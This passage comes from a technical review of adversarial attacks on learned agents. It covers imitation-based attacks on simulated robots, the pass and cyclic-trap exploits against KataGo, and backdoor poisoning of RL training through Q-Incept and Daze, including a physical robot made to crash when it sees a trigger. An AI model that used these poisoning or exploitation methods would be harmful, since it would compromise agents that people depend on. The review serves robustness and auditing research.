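$$2K\max_s\sqrt{D_{KL}\big(\pi_\alpha(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_\alpha^*(\cdot\mid s)\big)},$$

where $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two policies' action probabilities are. As the attacker settles down, the difference shrinks to zero. However, $K$ contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 when $\gamma=0.99$. The bound shows that the imitator approaches the right target but gives almost no idea of how accurate it is partway through training.

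A variant called E-APIL also rewards the imitator for predicting actions that would hurt the attacker. This extra reward is meant to make up for the shortage of examples to imitate early in training.

Bui and colleagues tested the attacks on four of the robot games, with 1,000 games per result. They then repeated the test with the attacker's view of the victim blanked out. Each cell in the table gives the normal win rate in percent, followed by the rate for the blinded attacker:

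| Game | Gleave's attack | Guo's method | APIL | E-APIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kick and Defend | 48 / 48 | 80 / 80 | 85 / 85 | 89 / 89 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 56 / 48 | 68 / 65 | 58 / 62 | 67 / 68 |
| Sumo Humans | 22 / 0 | 36 / 1 | 73 / 69 | 72 / 66 |
| Sumo Ants | 10 / 7 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 3 / 3 |

APIL keeps the objective of Guo's method and adds the imitator, so the difference between their results roughly measures what the predictions contributed. The win rate rose by 37 points in Sumo Humans and 5 in Kick and Defend, fell by 10 in You Shall Not Pass, and stayed the same in Sumo Ants, where most games ended in draws. The large gain in Sumo Humans is hard to attribute to chance. The smaller differences are less convincing, because Gong and colleagues' results for Guo's method on the same four games differ from the ones used here by 2 to 7 points.

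Bui and colleagues take the blinded results as evidence that the predictions carry useful information about the victim. In Sumo Humans, blinding reduced Guo's attacker from 36% to 1% but APIL only from 73% to 69%. Another explanation is that APIL's attacker learned a routine that works without watching the victim. Bui and colleagues report that it kneels on both knees and dodges the victim's attacks. A stable kneeling position may work without any warning of those attacks, although dodging needs some. Testing the blinded attacker without the predictions would show how much they mattered.

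The results for Kick and Defend are identical with and without blinding for every attacker, including an ordinary opponent. Either the attacker doesn't need to see the kicker in that game, or the second set of results is a copy of the first.

No attacker in the paper's experiments sees the victim's true action probabilities, so the results don't measure how much of the benefit of access the imitator recovers. The E-APIL results suggest that the most accurate copy may not be the most useful. E-APIL's imitator gives up some accuracy to oppose the attacker, yet its attacker did 4 points better than APIL's in Kick and Defend and 9 points better in You Shall Not Pass. This may be because practising against pessimistic predictions makes the attacker more careful.

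### Estimated and true signals in one experiment

Casper's 2021 thesis compared estimated signals with real ones. Casper considered an outsider who has recordings of the victim's ordinary play, including its rewards, but can't easily practise against it. For a self-driving car, practising against the real vehicle would be slow and expensive, while recordings of normal driving might be plentiful. But the recordings don't show what would have happened if the victim had acted differently.

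Casper built two models of the victim from such recordings. One, GAIL-RL, is a GAIL imitator trained on a mixture of rewards, with a weight of 0.75 on imitation and 0.25 on the rewards from the victim's recorded games. Casper added the game rewards because a pure imitator's critic learns to estimate how well the imitator will fool the discriminator, which has little to do with football. With the mixture, the critic provides a rough estimate of the victim's value.

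The other model, Black-box Adversarial Q Estimation (BAQE), tries to learn the victim's Q-function inside the discriminator. For a state $s$ and action $a$, followed by $s'$ and $a'$, the discriminator calculates

$$D=\frac{e^{f}}{e^{f}+\pi_\theta(a\mid s)},\qquad f=r(s)+\gamma h(s',a')-h(s,a),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the imitator's policy and $D$ is the estimated probability that the action came from the victim. The function $h$ is the part that should become the victim's Q-function.

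This derivation has a gap. The optimal discriminator has $f$ equal to the logarithm of the victim's probability of taking action $a$. If $h$ were the true Q-function, $f$ would instead average zero for each action, because $Q(s,a)$ equals the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Zero matches the log-probability only when the victim is certain to take that action. Casper also gives a version with the two $h$ terms exchanged, which doesn't remove the mismatch. So $h$ may contain useful information about the victim's preferences without being its Q-function.

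GAIL-RL predicted the victim's play much better than BAQE did. After 3 million training steps, the two GAIL-RL imitators each agreed with the victim's most likely action 67% of the time, while the two BAQE imitators agreed with it 36% and 27% of the time. Casper suggests that using the game's actual reward in the discriminator may have hurt BAQE, since the victim doesn't perfectly pursue that reward.

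Casper then trained four kinds of football attacker for 5 million steps. One was a black-box control, one saw the victim's real outputs, one saw GAIL-RL's estimates, and one saw BAQE's. The training curves gave some evidence that the real outputs and the BAQE estimates sped up learning, but not the GAIL-RL estimates. This would be surprising, because BAQE imitated the victim much less well than GAIL-RL did, but BAQE gave the attacker an estimate for each of the 19 actions, while GAIL-RL gave only a single value.

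But Casper ran only two attackers of each kind, and their results varied widely. The experiment provides all three quantities needed to calculate what share of the access gap estimation recovers, but they are too noisy for a meaningful answer. The victims were also poor players, beating untrained agents by only about 3 points per game. After 15 million steps, the control attackers beat the victims by 11.9 and 10.8. Casper points out that an attacker can beat a weak victim with generally good play, so a model of that particular victim may add little.

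The same problem affects another of the thesis's experiments, in which attackers practised against a GAIL-RL imitator for 10 million steps and then did well against the victim from the start. Practice against any reasonable opponent might have prepared them equally well, but the experiment did not include attackers trained that way.

The later football paper used 20 victims and far more training, but it no longer tested attackers that estimate the victim's internal signals. Casper and colleagues leave attacks that use a learned model of the victim to future work. They therefore report a large advantage for attackers with true access to these signals, but no comparable figure for outsiders who estimate them.

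### Do white-box methods favour defenders?

Casper and colleagues argue that white-box attack methods help defenders more than attackers, because developers can read their agent's internal state and can usually keep it from outsiders. The football attackers need the victim's signals during every game, so a stolen copy of a trained attacker would be of little use to an outsider without those signals. But if the attacker's useful moves depend only on the visible state of the game, an outsider could still learn them with enough practice and exploit the same weakness.

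The size of the defender's advantage depends on how well outsiders can estimate what they can't read. Bui and colleagues' results suggest that an imitator, which can be trained without access to the victim's network, can make a large difference in at least one game. The thesis recommends restricting even recordings of normal play because all its limited-access attacks rely on them, but this would be difficult for any agent that works in public.

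Flaws are also easier to find than to fix. After Gleave and colleagues retrained a victim against its adversary in You Shall Not Pass, the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. But a new adversary trained against the retrained victim won at least as often as the first had before the retraining. When Gong and colleagues retrained a victim in the same game, the share of games it didn't lose rose from 18% to 76% against their attacker but fell from 55% to 37% against a regular opponent. White-box attackers also failed to improve robust training on HalfCheetah, which is another reason to be cautious about how much defenders gain.

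Casper and colleagues also argue that a thorough audit may require more than access through an interface, which is all a company may prefer to give outside auditors. The football results support this when training is limited. An auditor allowed 5 million steps without internal signals would have found a much weaker attack than one who could read the activations, and might have judged the victim safer than it was. With many more steps, the difference might disappear.

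The football attackers used the victim's activations, value estimate or action probabilities at each step, but not its weights or gradients. A company could give an auditor the same access through a special interface without handing over the network, though the auditor might want the weights for other kinds of attack.

The evidence for language models is weaker. With 150,000 steps, the GPT-2 attackers did about as well whether or not they could read the model's activations. Even the black-box attackers could change those activations, which an ordinary interface doesn't allow, so their success doesn't show what an auditor could find by sending prompts and reading the replies.

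## Go: modelling the victim exactly or approximately

Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. Their attackers could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies. KataGo also searches ahead before it moves, so the attacker has to decide how much of that search to reproduce.

### How KataGo chooses a move

In Go, two players take turns either placing a stone on a grid of 19 by 19 points or passing. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The game ends when the players pass one after the other, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

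KataGo's network has two main outputs. The policy head gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value head estimates the chance of winning from the current position. Monte Carlo tree search combines the two. The program walks down a tree of possible continuations, adds one new position at the end, evaluates it with the network, and starts again from the top. Each addition is a visit. On its own turns in the tree, the program follows the move $c$ with the highest

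$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(c)},$$

where $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after that move, $\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for it, $N$ is the number of visits below the current position and $n(c)$ is the number that went through $c$. The first term favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves that the policy head rates highly but the search has hardly tried, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. On the opponent's turns, the program uses the same rule with the values reversed. When the search ends, it usually plays the move with the most visits.

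With one visit per move, KataGo plays directly from its policy head, which Wang and colleagues call playing without search. They estimate that without search it plays about as well as a top-100 European player, and that with more than 128 visits per move it is better than any human.

### Predicting the victim's replies

The attacker, or adversary, learned in much the same way as KataGo, but it played only against a frozen copy of the victim and learned only from its own moves. Its network started from random weights because the attacker was not allowed to read the victim's weights. An attacker that always loses has little to learn from, so Wang and colleagues started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved it to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold.

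Ordinary tree search assumes that the opponent judges positions as the searching program does. That would be a mistake here, since the adversary wants to exploit moves that only the victim would make. Wang and colleagues therefore changed what happens on the victim's turns in the adversary's tree. They call the result adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, or A-MCTS, and tested three variants:

- A-MCTS-S draws the victim's reply from its policy head. This takes one run of the victim's network. It is an accurate model of a victim that doesn't search, but it tends to underestimate one that does.
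- A-MCTS-S++ also averages the policy head's output over rotations and reflections of the board, as KataGo does when it chooses a real move. This can make simulating the victim eight times as expensive.
- A-MCTS-R runs a new KataGo search at every victim turn in the tree. With the victim's own settings, this is a perfect model apart from the randomness in the search. For an adversary with 600 visits and a victim with 4,096, it takes roughly 2.5 million network evaluations for one move.

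Comparing A-MCTS-R with A-MCTS-S shows how much an attacker gains from an accurate model of the search when it can already run the network.

The approximate model can lead the adversary to choose a worse move. Suppose move A wins if the victim passes next and loses otherwise, while move B wins 60% of the time whatever the victim does. The victim's policy head passes with probability 0.9, but after searching, the victim passes only 20% of the time. With A-MCTS-S, the adversary expects A to win 90% of the time, so it plays A and wins 20% of the time. With A-MCTS-R, it plays B and wins 60% of the time. If the victim still passed 90% of the time after searching, both variants would choose A.

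Wang and colleagues also propose a way to predict a searching victim with less computation, by fine-tuning a copy of its network on the moves it actually plays. This would take no more computation per move than A-MCTS-S, but the attacker would need the victim's weights. An attacker could instead train a predictor from scratch, like the imitator that Bui and colleagues used, though Wang and colleagues expect this to take more play in Go than the tens of millions of steps it took with simulated robots.

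### The pass trick

The first adversary trained only against versions of KataGo that didn't search. After training with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, it beat the strongest of these versions in 99.9% of games. This pass-adversary secures one corner and leaves stray stones in the areas that KataGo surrounds. KataGo then passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Human players would agree to remove the stray stones before counting. Under the computer rules used in these games, which were also used in KataGo's training, an area containing enemy stones earns no points.

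In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, its value head always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%.

Wang and colleagues then gave the victim 8 visits per move and kept the same trained adversary at 200 visits. The adversary won 15% of games with A-MCTS-S and 88% with A-MCTS-R. This comparison isolates the effect of knowing the victim better than any other experiment described so far, because the adversary's network, its training and its opponent were identical in both cases. A-MCTS-R uses more computing, but giving the adversary more visits with A-MCTS-S did not raise its win rate, so the gap must come mostly from predicting the victim's replies correctly.

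The advantage disappeared when the victim searched a little more. At 16 visits, the adversary won only 8% of games even with A-MCTS-R, and at 32 or more visits it could no longer exploit the victim with either model. An exact model helps an attacker time a trick, but the trick still fails if the victim's search shows that passing loses.

The 15% also isn't the best that an attacker using the policy head to predict the victim's moves could do against a victim searching with 8 visits. The adversary had never trained against a victim that searched, so it couldn't have learned from experience where the policy head's predictions go wrong.

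### The cyclic trap

To block the pass trick, Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result. The pass-adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games. They trained a new adversary against the defended program, again with A-MCTS-S, and it found a different weakness.

This cyclic adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around a small group of the adversary's. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For much of this time KataGo could easily save the ring, but it usually rates its chance of winning above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts the empty points next to the ring several times because it can't detect when the count has gone all the way round.

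| Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

The first two rows are for the defended KataGo and the last two for the ordinary one. The adversary used 600 visits in all four. Wang and colleagues state that it used A-MCTS-S in the last two tests. They don't name the variant where they report the 95.7% figure, but A-MCTS-R took too much compute for them to test it fully against victims with more than 128 visits, so this result almost certainly comes from an approximate model too.

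The cyclic-adversary beat a victim with 4,096 visits while modelling it as a player that doesn't search, although the same simplification had made the pass-adversary fail against a victim with 8 visits. One reason is that KataGo's search evaluates new positions with the same network that misjudges the ring, so searching doesn't correct the error unless the tree reaches far enough to show the capture. Until then, the searching victim misses the danger much as its policy head does, so the policy head is an accurate enough model of the victim in these positions. A short search reveals the pass trick, however, because the victim loses as soon as the adversary passes in reply.

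The other reason is that the cyclic-adversary went on to train against victims with up to 131,072 visits. Its search still modelled the victim incorrectly, but its network learned from the results of games against the real, searching victim. It also seems to have learned to hide the trap better. In 25 games that an earlier version won against victims with less search, the victim's last chance to save the game came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In 25 games that the final version won against victims with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

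The earlier version helps separate the two explanations, because it exploited the same weakness but had trained only against victims with up to 256 visits. It won all its test games with A-MCTS-R and did worse with A-MCTS-S++. The final version did so well with A-MCTS-S against victims with up to 128 visits that A-MCTS-R could not improve on it. At least at those search budgets, more training had made up for the cruder model of the victim.

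An accurate model of the victim still helped at the end of some games. Wang and colleagues examined 50 games against a victim with a million visits. The adversary lost 9 of them, and in 5 of those a Go expert found that the adversary had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. In other lost games, the adversary sometimes delayed capturing the ring because it predicted that the victim would keep ignoring the threat, and the victim's search then found the move that saved it.

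The researchers replayed the 5 losing decisions with A-MCTS-R, giving the simulated victim different amounts of search:

| Visits given to the simulated victim | Mistakes corrected, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 4 |
| 100,000 | 5 |

If the adversary had gone on to win all five games, its win rate would have risen from 82% to 92%. Simulating 100 visits would have corrected three of the mistakes and required about 60,000 extra evaluations per move, 6% of the number the victim used for its own search. An attacker may therefore get much of the benefit without an exact model. However, five positions picked from lost games can't show how often A-MCTS-R would have made new mistakes elsewhere.

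### AlphaZero and games with hidden cards

Timbers and colleagues also ran their attack, approximate best response, against a copy of AlphaZero in Go. KataGo builds on AlphaZero's training method. As in A-MCTS-S, the attacker's search drew the victim's replies from the victim's policy head, while the real victim searched before each move.

According to Wang and colleagues, this attack won 90% of games against AlphaZero when AlphaZero played without search and 65% when it had 800 visits. The drop may come partly from the attacker's inaccurate model and partly from the victim playing better. Separating the two effects would require a version of the attack that simulates the victim's search.

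Timbers and colleagues designed their method for card games as well, where the victim's policy also helps the attacker infer the victim's hand. Before each walk down the search tree, the attacker samples a possible hand for the victim from the exact probabilities implied by the cards the attacker can see, the victim's actions so far and the victim's policy. It then plays out the walk as if the victim held those cards, and averages the results over many hands.

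For example, suppose that half of all hands are strong, and the victim raises with 80% of its strong hands and 20% of its weak ones. After a raise, the chance that the victim holds a strong hand is

$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=80\%.$$

In poker, an attacker with a poor model of the victim can misjudge the victim's current hand as well as its next action. For example, if strong and weak hands are equally likely, an attacker who wrongly believes that the victim raises with 60% of its strong hands and 40% of its weak ones will see a raise and put the chance of a strong hand at 60%. In Go, both players see the whole board, so a poor model affects only the attacker's predictions of the victim's moves. An exact model is therefore likely to be more useful in poker than in Go, although neither paper tests this.

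### Other Go programs and human attackers

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic-adversary on two strong programs it had never played. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Even the best human players almost never beat these programs, so the weakness is clearly not unique to KataGo. But the same adversary won 97.3% of games against the ordinary KataGo with 4,096 visits, so the gap between attacking with and without access to the victim is very large.

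In these games, the adversary had not trained against the new victims, and its search still predicted their replies with KataGo's network instead of their own. Wang and colleagues did not test it with the correct network, which would have shown how much each gap in access mattered. Their results with different versions of KataGo suggest that training against the victim matters a great deal. As the pass-adversary specialised in beating the newest version, its win rate against an older, weaker one fell to about 22%.

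A human attacker did much better without access to any network. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the paper's co-authors, studied the adversary's games and learned to set the cyclic trap. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server, which was a KataGo bot run by someone else. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the trap against several more programs.

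Unlike the adversary, Pelrine was good at Go and could adapt when a victim did something unexpected. The adversary plays the rest of the game badly and ranked around the level of a novice against members of the public online. So the 3.5% and 6.1% measure how well one trained network carries over to other victims, and they greatly understate what an attacker without access can do once the weakness is known.

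Discovering the attack had taken far more access. The adversary needed about a million games against KataGo and 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had found a reliable way to exploit the ring. A private program could still be vulnerable to an attack that somebody worked out on a public one.

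### Retraining the attack against a defended KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with the cyclic trap already under way. By May 2023, the original cyclic-adversary lost all 400 games against the newest version with 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended program, and it won 47% of games against a victim with 4,096 visits. The retrained adversary still used a ring but built it slightly differently.

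*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to later versions of KataGo and other defences, using the same attack method and the same access to the victim's network. In the main result, a defended KataGo that never lost to the original cyclic-adversary lost 92% of games to an adversary retrained against it. The retraining used 8% as much computing as the defence. The paper doesn't give the victim's search budget for the 92% figure, but in its detailed results, retrained cyclic attacks on two later versions of KataGo won 65% and 75% of games at 4,096 visits.

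The table compares attacks trained on earlier or different victims with attacks retrained against the victim they are tested on. The victim's visits per move are in brackets.

| Victim | Earlier attack | Retrained attack |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% (1,600) | 47% (4,096) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% (4,096) | 75% (4,096) |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | about 3% (300) | 59% (4,096) |
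| Program with a different type of network | 2.5% (512) | 78% (65,536) |

These are also comparisons of access, because an attacker with only the earlier attack is like one who could practise on an old version of the program but not on the current one. The second row gives the clearest comparison, because the victim had the same search budget in both tests. The earlier attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. KataGo's developers then added positions from the attack to the training data, and the attack's win rate fell to 3%. Tseng and colleagues trained another adversary against the new version, starting from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version, and it won 75% of games. This extra training took less than 1% of the compute used to train the victim.

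Practice against the current version therefore added 72 points, although some of the difference may come from luck, because the two adversaries had different training histories and found different variants of the trap. Tseng and colleagues also report that a human expert could carry out the new attacks by hand, which is another reason to doubt that 3% is the limit for an attacker who has never practised on the latest version.

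Access to a program's earlier versions may help too. In the nine-round experiment, the researchers alternately trained a victim to resist the latest adversary and an adversary to beat the latest victim. The last adversary, which had trained against the victim in every round, still won 42% of games when the final victim used 65,536 visits. Two others, trained only against the final victim, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. The adversary trained in every round also used three to five times as much compute, so its advantage may not have come from training against earlier versions.

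The defences did make attacks require more compute. Over the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the victims. Teaching KataGo to resist an existing attack took little compute, but each victim remained vulnerable to new variants. To a human, these variants look much alike and are equally easy to defend against.

To test whether the weakness came from KataGo's use of a convolutional network, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which processes the board quite differently. The cyclic trap worked against it too, as the last row of the table shows. They suspect the cause is self-play, in which a program trains only against itself. They also mention that another group's program, which combines both types of network, resisted cyclic positions better but was still vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues did not attack the larger,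 stronger networks that KataGo's developers released from May 2024.

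## Backdoors planted in training: a converged value function or one learned during the attack

The Atari, robot and Go attacks targeted victims that had already finished training. In Q-Incept, a backdoor attack by Rathbun and colleagues, the attacker instead edits the training records so that the victim takes a chosen action when it sees a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen. To pick which records to edit, the attacker has to estimate how good the victim's recorded actions were. Rathbun and colleagues also tested Oracle-Incept, which starts with a fully trained estimate. Comparing the two gives a rough measure of how much the attacker loses by having to learn this estimate during the attack.

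### How the attack counts success

Write $\delta(s)$ for the state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^+$ for the target action and $\pi^+$ for the policy of the poisoned victim. The attack success rate is

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\pi^+(a^+\mid\delta(s))\big],$$

the average probability that the victim takes the target action when it sees the trigger. It doesn't measure harm. If the target action is to brake, the formula also gives credit for states in which the victim would have braked anyway.

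The second measure is the victim's average return when the trigger is absent, often reported as a percentage of the return of an agent trained on clean data. If a backdoor ruined the agent's ordinary play, someone would probably discover it before deploying the agent.

### Why the attacker needs values

Two earlier backdoor attacks, TrojDRL and SleeperNets, give the victim large false rewards for taking the target action. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where the training program keeps rewards between 0 and 1, the false rewards ranged from −5 to 6. A developer can catch such rewards with a simple range check, and many training programs clip them automatically.

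Q-Incept keeps every reward within the normal range, so it needs another way to make the target action attractive. Suppose the target action in the toy problem ends the game, while the other action leads to Prosper and a return of 9. With only a false reward, which can be at most 1, ending the game is worth at most 1, so the victim learns to ignore the trigger. But the attacker can also take a record in which the victim went to Prosper, add the trigger, and change the recorded action to ending the game. In the altered record, ending the game leads to Prosper, so it is worth 10 with the false reward.

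This works only if the step turned out well. Relabelling a bad move would teach the victim that the target action has bad consequences. The attacker can alter only a small share of steps, so it scores each one with an estimated Q-function $\hat Q$:

$$F(s,a)=\hat Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{s',a'}\big[\hat Q(s',a')\big].$$

The second term is the average estimate over the victim's ordinary play. The attacker picks steps at random but favours scores far from zero, so a step with a score of 2 or −2 is about seven times as likely to be picked as one with a score of 0. It adds the trigger to each chosen step and, if the score is positive, changes the recorded action to the target action. It then sets the reward to the highest value seen so far if the recorded action is the target action, and to the lowest otherwise. Finally, it shifts the previous step's reward in the opposite direction, as far as the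 limits allow, to keep the values of ordinary states about the same.

The average covers all states, so a step can score highly because the victim was in a good position, whatever action it took. Even with a perfect Q-function, the score would not always identify good actions.

### Learning the values during the attack

The attacker estimates action values by training a deep Q-network on the victim's unaltered play. The network's estimates are effectively random at first, and the attacker waits until part of the victim's training has passed before altering anything.

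The table shows how much training the network could have had by then, calculated from the settings that Rathbun and colleagues list. Highway Merge is a simulated driving task, Safety Car is a simulated robot that must navigate safely, and in CAGE-2 the agent defends a computer network. All the victims learned with PPO.

| Task | Victim's training steps | Network updates before the first alteration | Share of steps poisoned | Q-Incept's ASR |
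|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway Merge | 100,000 | up to 5,000 | 10% | 61.60% |
| Safety Car | 3 million | up to 30,000 | 0.1% | 100% |
| CAGE-2 | 5 million | up to 50,000 | 1% | 93.21% |
| Q\*bert | 15 million | up to 20,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

On Highway Merge, where the attacker had by far the least time to learn, the poisoned victims still earned 98% of the normal return when the trigger was absent.

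Changing estimates cause an extra problem when the victim reuses old data. PPO discards each batch after learning from it, but a DQN victim stores records and reuses them much later. Rathbun and colleagues expected records altered early in training to lose some of their effect as the victim's policy and the attacker's network changed, so against DQN victims they altered the records each time the victim drew them from storage. Q-Incept reached 92.6% on Q\*bert this way with 0.5% of steps poisoned.

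### The oracle test

Rathbun and colleagues tested whether Q-Incept did poorly on Highway Merge because its method was wrong or because its network learned too slowly. They gave Oracle-Incept a Q-function already trained to convergence on the task. With 10% of steps poisoned, Oracle-Incept averaged 93.38%, almost 32 points more than Q-Incept. Under the same reward limits, SleeperNets and TrojDRL both stayed below 2%.

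The Q-Incept paper concludes that better Q-function estimates lead to more successful attacks. The result makes it unlikely that the method itself was unsuited to Highway Merge. But Q-Incept's average comes from only five training runs, with a reported standard deviation of 23.29 points.

The CAGE-2 result helps to check what that standard deviation means. Its average over five runs is 93.21%, and no run can exceed 100%, so the spread is largest if four runs reached 100% and one reached about 66%. The sample standard deviation, which divides by 4, would then be 15.2, and the population standard deviation, which divides by 5, would be 13.6. The reported 15.13 fits a sample standard deviation across five runs, with four of them close to 100%. It is too large for a standard error, which could be at most 6.8.

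If the Highway Merge figure has the same meaning, a 95% interval for Q-Incept's average is

$$61.60\pm2.776\times\frac{23.29}{\sqrt5}\approx61.60\pm28.9,$$

or 32.7% to 90.5%. Oracle-Incept's 93.38% lies just above this range, but it is uncertain too. The paper's text gives no standard deviation for it, although the 100% limit again narrows the possibilities. Five runs that average 93.38% can have a sample standard deviation of at most 14.8. With that much spread, a 95% interval for the difference between the attacks runs from about 2 to 61 points. With no spread at all, it runs from about 3 to 61. The oracle's Q-function probably helped, but five runs can't show whether it helped a little or a lot. Even these intervals are rough, because the formula assumes a bell curve and success rates bunch up near 100%.

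Choosing the task where Q-Incept did worst could also exaggerate the difference, since an unusually bad set of runs would probably improve if repeated. But bad luck is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Q-Incept averaged 53.03% on the same task with 7.5% of steps poisoned.

### Accuracy, timing and the missing control

Oracle-Incept has more information than Q-Incept about the task, but not about the victim. Its Q-function has converged, meaning that its estimates stopped changing during training, but they may still be wrong. They are also values for the best policy in the ordinary task, while the theory behind Q-Incept calls for the values of the victim's current policy in the poisoned environment. An attacker with those values might do better than Oracle-Incept's 93.38%, so that result isn't an upper bound.

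The oracle's estimates were available from the start and stayed fixed, which may have helped the attack as much as their accuracy. While Q-Incept's network is still changing, the attacker may relabel a step early in training and leave a nearly identical one alone later, giving the victim contradictory training data. A fixed Q-function would avoid this even if it were mediocre. Stopping the oracle's training at several points and running the attack with each frozen network could separate the effects of accuracy and consistency. It would also test Rathbun and colleagues' claim that success scales with accuracy, which they base on only two levels of accuracy.

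Another useful control would be an attacker who relabels randomly chosen steps, without any Q-function. Rathbun and colleagues tested the reverse on CAGE-2, keeping the scores but leaving the recorded actions unchanged, and success fell from 93.21% to under 5%. The attack therefore needs relabelling there, but it may not need the scores. A partly trained victim already chooses good actions much of the time, and random relabelling would often select those steps. Without this control, we can't say how much Q-Incept recovers of the benefit of knowing the values.

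More poisoning can also make up for imperfect value estimates. On CAGE-2, Q-Incept's success rose from about 30% with 0.5% of steps poisoned to 100% with 1.5%, although the attacker learned its values in the same way. An oracle run at 0.5% would show whether better values could also raise success, and would test the conclusion on a second task.

Rathbun and colleagues describe Oracle-Incept as a hypothetical attack by someone with direct access to the unaltered task. This access is easy to get for Highway Merge, because the simulator is public and anyone can train a Q-function on it without access to the victim. Keeping the victim's network secret would therefore not stop the attacker, though keeping the training task private might, but only if values learned during the attack are much less useful than those learned beforehand.

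### Daze: a backdoor without rewards

An attacker who can't see the rewards can't learn a Q-function in the usual way. In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) study an attacker who built the simulator the victim trains in. The simulator receives actions and returns states, but the victim's own software calculates the rewards, so the attacker can't see or change them.

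The Daze attack occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the victim takes the target action, the simulator ignores that action and returns the same state without the trigger, and the victim chooses again. If the victim does anything else, the simulator replaces its choices with random actions for several steps. The simulator also marks the observations during these steps, so the victim can learn to associate marked observations with poor results.

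In the toy problem, suppose the trigger appears at Start and the target action is again to end the game. A half-trained victim that obeys gets to choose again. Its usual policy is worth 7.2, or 6.48 after the discount for the extra step. If it disobeys, a random choice between the two actions is worth 4.5, so obeying is better. For a victim that always chooses well, obeying is worth 8.1 and disobeying is still worth 4.5. The attacker never has to calculate these values, because the victim's own policy supplies the good action.

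Rathbun and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in the altered simulator takes the target action whenever the trigger appears, and is also optimal in the original task. The proof assumes that acting at random is never part of an optimal policy, which is true of most practical tasks. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly a victim will learn such a policy. In the toy problem, a victim that still acts at random gains nothing by taking the target action, since a second random choice is no better than the first.

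With the trigger in 0.3% of training steps, Daze achieved attack success rates of 97.6% to 99.9% on four Atari games, compared with 99.2% to 100% for Q-Incept. On three simulated robot tasks, where success means that every part of the victim's action is within 0.2 of the target, Daze reached 92.4% to 98.5%. Adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets, which alter rewards while Daze does not, reached at most 65.5% on these tasks. Success also depended on the size of the penalty. On Hopper, with the trigger in 1% of steps, success rose from 40% to 92% when the setting that controls how long the random actions last was increased from 1 to 8.

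Rathbun and colleagues also trained a wheeled robot to cross an intersection and ran the poisoned policy on real hardware. Without the trigger, the robot waited for another robot to pass. When the trigger, a foam plus sign, hung in its view, it kept driving and crashed into the other robot.

These results show that an attacker can plant a reliable backdoor without knowing any values. Values may still be useful to Q-Incept, because its attacker edits records of what has already happened and so has to find steps that went well. Daze's attacker controls what the victim's actions do during training, so it can make disobedience lead to worse outcomes without knowing which actions are good.

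Rathbun and colleagues nevertheless treat Q-Incept and SleeperNets as upper bounds on success in the Atari games, because both attacks can read and change the rewards. That access doesn't make them upper bounds here, since neither attack can change how the simulator responds. On Frogger, Daze did slightly better than Q-Incept (99.9% against 99.2%), though the difference could be chance.

The amount of tampering also differs. Random actions affected up to another 0.23% of steps in the Atari games and another 2% on HalfCheetah, where the trigger appeared in only 1%. The Daze paper reports a return of 17,749 for Q-Incept on Q\*bert with a stated 0.3% of steps poisoned, but the 2025 result with the same return used 0.1%. Q-Incept may therefore have poisoned only a third as many steps as stated. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't perfectly fair.

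Both attacks reach close to 100% on Atari, so value information can make little difference there. Highway Merge would be a better test, but the Daze experiments don't include it. Victims in Highway Merge train for only 100,000 steps, and Daze gives them little incentive to follow the trigger until they perform better than random. Daze might therefore also perform poorly there, even though it has no Q-function to learn.

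## Bandits and action manipulation: the proven cost of not knowing the values

Five training runs were too few to show how much Q-Incept, Rathbun and colleagues' backdoor attack, would gain from better value estimates. For simpler learners, researchers can prove limits on this kind of gain. The simplest case is the multi-armed bandit, named after a row of slot machines. In each round, the learner picks one of $K$ options, called arms, and receives a random reward whose average depends only on the arm. News sites use bandit algorithms to choose which articles to show, with clicks as the reward.

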